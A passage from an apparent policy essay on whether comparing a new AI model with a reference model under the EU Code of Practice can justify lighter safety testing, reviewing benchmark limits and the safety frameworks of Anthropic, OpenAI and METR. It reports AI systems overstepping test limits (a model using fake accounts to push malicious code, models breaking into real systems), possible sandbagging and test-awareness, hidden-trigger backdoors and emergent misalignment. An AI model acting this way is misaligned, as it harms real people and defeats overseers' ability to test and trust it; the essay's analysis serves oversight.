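It distorts a comparison less than an absolute estimate of risk, though, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out. The ranking goes wrong when the models differ in something the benchmark leaves out. Suppose a reference model agrees to answer 30% of hacking questions and gets 60% of those right, while a new model agrees to answer 90% and gets 50% of those right. A benchmark that counts only answered questions ranks the new model as weaker, but an attacker gets correct answers to 45% of his questions from the new model and 18% from the reference model.

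A human uplift study avoids this problem. Researchers have run such studies alongside automated tests for some time. Meta, for example, released one with its cybersecurity benchmark suite *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). To check whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, researchers would have to give models with different scores to comparable groups of people and see whether the higher-scoring models help more. The Code doesn't require this for its comparison. Without it, a developer whose small model scores eight points lower in virology can't say how many fewer people could make a weapon with its help.

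Benchmarks can also miss how a model reaches its score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A benchmark that records only whether the model found the data would give it the same score whether or not it stayed inside the simulation.

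Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training, or the models recognising that they were in a test. Only better training would make a newer model safer in use, so the cause matters when comparing models. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which would make it look less capable than it is.

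For loss of control, it isn't clear what developers should compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she notes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

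Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because developers test their models differently. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about their methods for bringing out dangerous abilities, and five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had reported none. OpenAI had allowed 12 attempts at each hacking challenge when testing GPT-5, while Google had allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model solves a challenge in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A developer that relies on published scores for its reference model could therefore be comparing test procedures more than models.

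### The same ability with more access or more users

Two models that have the same abilities and behave alike can still pose different risks because of where and how people use them. The sources of systemic risk that Samwald and colleagues list include the number of users, tools, computing power, the degree of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails.

The number of users can affect risk as much as a large difference in behaviour. If a model did something seriously harmful once in every ten million conversations, this would happen about every ten days at a million conversations a day, and ten times a day at 100 million. A cheap small model could easily attract the larger audience. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and it applies better to harms such as manipulation than to rare attacks by a few skilled people.

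More direct evidence about access comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In a properly isolated test, the same actions would have harmed no one and might have earned a good score.

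The developer also didn't know about the difference at the time. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after noticing that the first scan had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which limited the danger. But if Anthropic had compared two models during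 those eleven months, it would have credited both with a safeguard that wasn't running on contractors' chats.

### When lower ability is good evidence

The comparison still has some value. A model that can't carry out an attack is safe in that respect, however badly it behaves and however many people use it. The remaining question is how large the gap in ability must be to outweigh every other difference between the models.

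The formula at the start of the section multiplies the chance of success by the number of attempts. If the reference succeeds at a harmful task 60% of the time and the new model 5%, people would have to attempt the task 12 times as often with the new model to cause the same expected harm. If the new model succeeds 54% of the time, 11% more attempts would be enough. The two copies of the late o3 version differed almost tenfold in how often they broke a promise. This shows that differences in behaviour can be large enough to overturn any close comparison, although it doesn't measure catastrophic behaviour. If the new model is much weaker than the reference, the comparison can withstand far larger differences in behaviour.

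Outside reviewers have relied on limited ability in the same way. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to claim its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

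The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but required no redactions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also given limited capabilities as a reason to agree that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. Experts who doubt that they could detect misalignment but still accept that a model is safe enough are relying mainly on its limited abilities.

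Whether a reference's safety carries over to another model depends on why the developer accepted the reference. If it was accepted because it couldn't cause the harm, the same reason applies to a new model that scores no higher on good tests. But if the reference was highly capable and was accepted for its good behavior or strong safeguards, the new model's scores don't measure either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of argument, and lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

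The argument that a model is low-risk because it lacks dangerous abilities is getting weaker at the frontier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. As leading models become able to cause serious harm, developers will have to rely more on behaviour and safeguards to justify releasing them, and benchmark comparisons are least reliable for showing that two models match in those respects.

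### What the Code's third condition would catch

The Code's condition on known differences would work well for some of the failures described above and poorly for others.

| Difference between the new model and its reference | Would the condition catch it? |
|---|---|
| The new model has a web browser or other new tools | Yes, because the developer knows about them |
| The new model is much cheaper or will have many more users | Probably, as "other reasonable grounds" to expect a higher risk |
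| The new model has had much more reinforcement learning | Probably, if the developer considers how this affects behaviour |
| Some of the training data causes misalignment | Only if the developer recognises the data as harmful or tests for the effect |
| The new model misbehaves only when a certain word appears | Only if someone finds the word |
| A filter isn't running for some users | Not until someone notices |
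| The benchmarks rank the models wrongly on help to attackers | Only if the developer has other evidence |

Betley and colleagues trained models that seemed normal until a hidden trigger word appeared in the user's message. Two such models could pass every ordinary test with identical results.

The wording leaves the most room for argument when the cause is bad training data. A developer might say that it couldn't reasonably foresee that flawed code would make a model hostile. That was a fair defence before the first results came out in February 2025, but it isn't now. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict which prompts would elicit bad behaviour by measuring how close the original model's internal representations of the prompts were to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank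 correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always produced worse behaviour.

That makes the effect fairly foreseeable for a developer that knows its data is harmful, but not for one that has no reason to suspect the data. Reinforcement learning is a clearer case, because the developer always knows how much it has used. Given the o3 results, a developer whose new model was trained with much more reinforcement learning than the reference model should at least check whether the new model has become less honest.

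The Code does more to reveal such differences than the condition alone suggests. Samwald and colleagues require the developer's own evaluations to bring out a model's propensities as well as its capabilities where appropriate. If those tests show that the new model deceives users more often than the reference model does, the claim fails. But the Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to run the same behaviour tests on both models.

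Closing that gap need not take much work. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items that AI judges can score, which takes far less effort than a study with human participants. A developer could run similar tests on both models and report each kind of behaviour separately. It should also test the formats people will actually use, because Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code brought out misalignment even in some models that had shown none before.

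Such tests would still miss a trigger nobody thought to try, or a filter that had stopped running for one group of users. Developers are more likely to find these by monitoring after release.

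## How AI developers use such comparisons in practice

Before any lawmaker proposed it, some AI developers were already comparing new models with earlier ones to decide how much testing to do. They set out their rules for this in safety frameworks, public policies on how a company handles severe risks from its models. The exact wording of these frameworks matters because lawmakers increasingly use them to hold companies to account, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out.

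### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic later extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods.

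By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the rule had two stages. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. It was if either of these applied:

- its results on automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

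The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how well the developer uses it. If a company doubles its training compute and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises about fourfold. Anthropic called how to measure effective compute an open research question. It counted fine-tuning improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

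If a model was below the trigger, Anthropic could skip the comprehensive assessment, which involved a lot of work. In that assessment, Anthropic had to work out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe and show through tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to use versions without safeguards and try to get as much out of them as a realistic attacker could. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough from the danger thresholds.

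### More tolerance, but a fixed reference

This rule tolerated much larger increases than the EU Code does. A model with three times the effective compute of its reference would probably outperform it on many tests. Under the Code, such a model would fail the comparison unless the improvements were minor and didn't materially raise the risk.

The larger tolerance was defensible because the reference model had to have a safety margin. Under Anthropic's policy, the last assessed model had to be unlikely to reach a danger threshold without surprising advances in techniques that outsiders could apply to it. If it was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the increase to less than fourfold until the next safeguards were in place. A safe reference model under the Code may have no such margin, because its developer only has to find its risks acceptable.

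Anthropic's rule also prevented long chains of comparisons, because it compared each new model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. Suppose each new model has twice the effective compute of the one before. The second new model has four times the effective compute of the last assessed model, so it needs a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, no model in the series would have reached the fourfold trigger, and the fifth would have had 32 times the effective compute of the last comprehensively assessed model.

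The six-month limit was a cruder measure. It treated six months of minor adjustments the same as six months of rapid progress.

Both triggers also measured ability, not behaviour. If Anthropic had given a model much more reinforcement learning two months after a comprehensive assessment, the model could have become less honest without meeting either trigger. This was consistent with the rest of the policy, whose thresholds all concerned ability, but it meant that the triggers could miss changes in behaviour, just as a comparison based only on benchmarks could.

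### Comparisons that add duties

Developers can also use a comparison to decide that a model needs more protection. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model required stricter security than the company had, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it met that requirement. This limit was set at the first model's effective compute, rather than four times that amount.

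METR's template framework contains a similar rule for biological weapons. It names three models whose developers took precautions because the models might be able to give non-experts serious help with such weapons: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Any model that performs about as well on biological benchmarks counts as reaching the same risk tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, shows otherwise.

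Light benchmarks are better suited to deciding when to add precautions than when to drop a duty. If a comparison used to add precautions is wrong, the developer has usually taken some unnecessary ones, whereas wrongly dropping a duty can leave a dangerous ability undetected.

### Anthropic's current approach

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. The new policy relies more on public reporting.

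Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly", so outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has applied it correctly.

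This comparison mostly affects when a model gets a public risk analysis, not whether it gets one. A model that isn't significantly more capable can wait for the next Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic releases a model the day after the cut-off date for one report, publishes that report 30 days later and publishes the next one six months after that. The model would have been in use for about seven months before a report covered it. If Anthropic withdrew it before the next cut-off, the policy wouldn't require the company to cover it.

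Small steps could still add up, but only through models that Anthropic has analysed. An analysis in a system card, the document that developers publish about a model's testing and safety, is enough, so a model with a fairly brief one could become the new point of comparison. The 2025 rule was stricter because only a comprehensive assessment reset the baseline.

The Risk Report can also reduce duplicate work within a model family. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and must justify how it groups them. One analysis could cover a large model and smaller models in the same family, but the report must still include evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour. Anthropic suggests in its advice to the whole industry that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that a developer needn't write a new one for each release.

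None of this shows whether Anthropic uses the EU status, because Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for California's SB 53.

### OpenAI's fixed levels

OpenAI relies more on fixed levels of ability than on comparisons with an earlier model. The April 2025 version of its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, gave more frequent releases as a reason to develop "scalable evaluations", presumably tests that staff can easily repeat for many models.

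OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian requirements. Before release, OpenAI runs a set of tests on each model within the framework's scope. It decides in advance what scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new risk tier. For cyber-attacks, the second of three tiers includes models that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The third includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

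High scores don't prove that a model has reached a tier, though low scores can help rule it out. OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and expensive tests by outside organisations. It can apparently skip some of that work for a model that scores far below the level, although the framework doesn't state this directly.

Unlike a reference model, a fixed level doesn't move when the developer releases a slightly better model, so small increases can't accumulate unnoticed. But OpenAI has to choose the level correctly, because if it sets the level too high, the mistake applies to every model below it.

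OpenAI has a different rule for existing models. It "may" run "lighter-touch" tests "from time to time" when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed, but this wording does not require the tests. OpenAI uses the results to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new version of its Model Report. It presumably compares them with its last assessment of the model.

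### Google DeepMind and smaller developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, whose Frontier Safety Framework is listed as version 3.0. METR says the policies share capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need new safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework therefore also measures models against fixed levels, whatever it requires when the company updates a model.

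The list includes some smaller developers, such as Cohere and Magic, but not Mistral. Mistral may still have a framework, because it has signed the Code and every signatory commits to adopting one. The Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so a smaller signatory could have a detailed rule for updated models that only the AI Office has seen.

The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what they compare a model with and in how much they let the company skip.

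| Rule | Reference | Trigger for more work | What the developer can skip without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Last model to have had a comprehensive assessment | Four times the effective compute, six months of accumulated improvements, or a decision by the responsible officer | Further testing |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model | A separate public analysis before the next Risk Report |
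| OpenAI, new models | Fixed score levels for risk tiers | Scores suggesting that the model may have reached a new tier | Apparently some of the more expensive testing |
| OpenAI, updated models | Presumably the model as last assessed | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | A new full assessment and an updated Model Report, subject to the six-monthly check |

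Only OpenAI's framework explicitly uses the Code's status, and it does so in a separate clause on six-monthly updates.

### What a framework says about the EU status

METR's template shows what a fuller section on "similarly safe or safer" models might contain. It restates the conditions for the reference and the new model, lists what the developer may reduce and what it will still do, and explains what happens when a model loses that status. METR revised this section between August and November 2025, and most of the changes brought it closer to the Code.

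| Subject | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch tests | Something the developer may do under the streamlined process | Something it will still do |
| Doubts about the reference | Only those based on monitoring or incident reports | Any reasonable grounds |
| Publication | Not mentioned among the reductions | Less public information on the risks for which the model qualifies |
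| Loss of the status for reasons other than the reference | No specific rule | The full framework applies, with no six-month period |

The most useful change is to the lighter-touch tests. Readers could take the August text to mean that quick checks replaced the developer's ordinary evaluations. The November version makes these checks a minimum that the developer maintains, but it doesn't clearly commit the developer to the rigorous evaluations that the Code still requires for a qualifying model.

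The Code doesn't say which risks a model must qualify on before its developer can leave out the public summary. Under METR's new line on publication, the developer would reduce the information only for the risks on which the model qualifies. If a small model passed the comparison for manipulation but not for cyber-attacks, its developer would still publish the information on cyber-attacks. This partial exemption isn't set out in the Code's text, but it is sensible and fits the rest of the provision better than a full exemption would.

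Developers shouldn't treat the template as a safe standard to copy. In the November version, METR says it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, and it doesn't recommend its contents beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's published text is much shorter. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models. One reason it gives for skipping an update is that a model has the Code's "similarly safe or safer" status, and the framework cites Appendix 2.2 for this. The framework doesn't name any reference model or explain which benchmarks OpenAI would use, how large a difference it would ignore or who would decide.

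OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's in two places. The Code requires a model to qualify on every systemic risk the developer has identified, but OpenAI's clause doesn't include this condition. The Code drops the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, while OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities haven't "materially" changed. Under a literal reading, a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable wouldn't need the regular update.

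The missing words may matter less than they seem to. The document is a public summary, and the framework that the AI Office receives may be more precise. OpenAI's reference to Appendix 2.2 also brings in the Code's own conditions. The company separately promises to update a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. That promise should cover a serious change in behaviour if OpenAI notices it. The AI Office would still have good reason to ask for the missing words.

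OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release often addresses it better than testing beforehand. Without a good test, OpenAI would find it hard to show that a model qualifies on every risk, and so to justify skipping an update on this ground.

### Why actual use is hard to see

OpenAI's clause shows that a leading signatory has adopted the concept, but it does not show whether OpenAI has relied on the concept for any particular model. To tell, an outsider would need to know which model served as the reference, how both models scored, and which tests the developer left out because of the comparison. The Code requires the developer to justify the first two in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, not the public.

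System cards could fill part of the gap, but developers don't necessarily publish one for every model. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company has published them "with major releases". Smaller or slightly updated models, which are the most likely to qualify by comparison, are also the most likely to be released without a system card.

A short system card doesn't prove that a developer used the EU status. The developer might have found no qualified outside evaluator, run the tests without publishing them, or followed its own policy. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, for instance, a model clearly better than its predecessor could need no further testing but still fail the Code's comparison.

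The Code makes successful claims harder to see because it doesn't require developers to publish a summary of the Model Report for a qualifying model. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that developers don't use the status. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has used it, and that any use would have a 20% chance of leaving a public trace, finding no trace should lower the observer's estimate only to about 44%.

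The AI Office is in a much better position because it can count the claims in the Model Reports it receives. It could publish yearly totals for each systemic risk and report how often the reference model predated July 2025, without naming companies or revealing test results.
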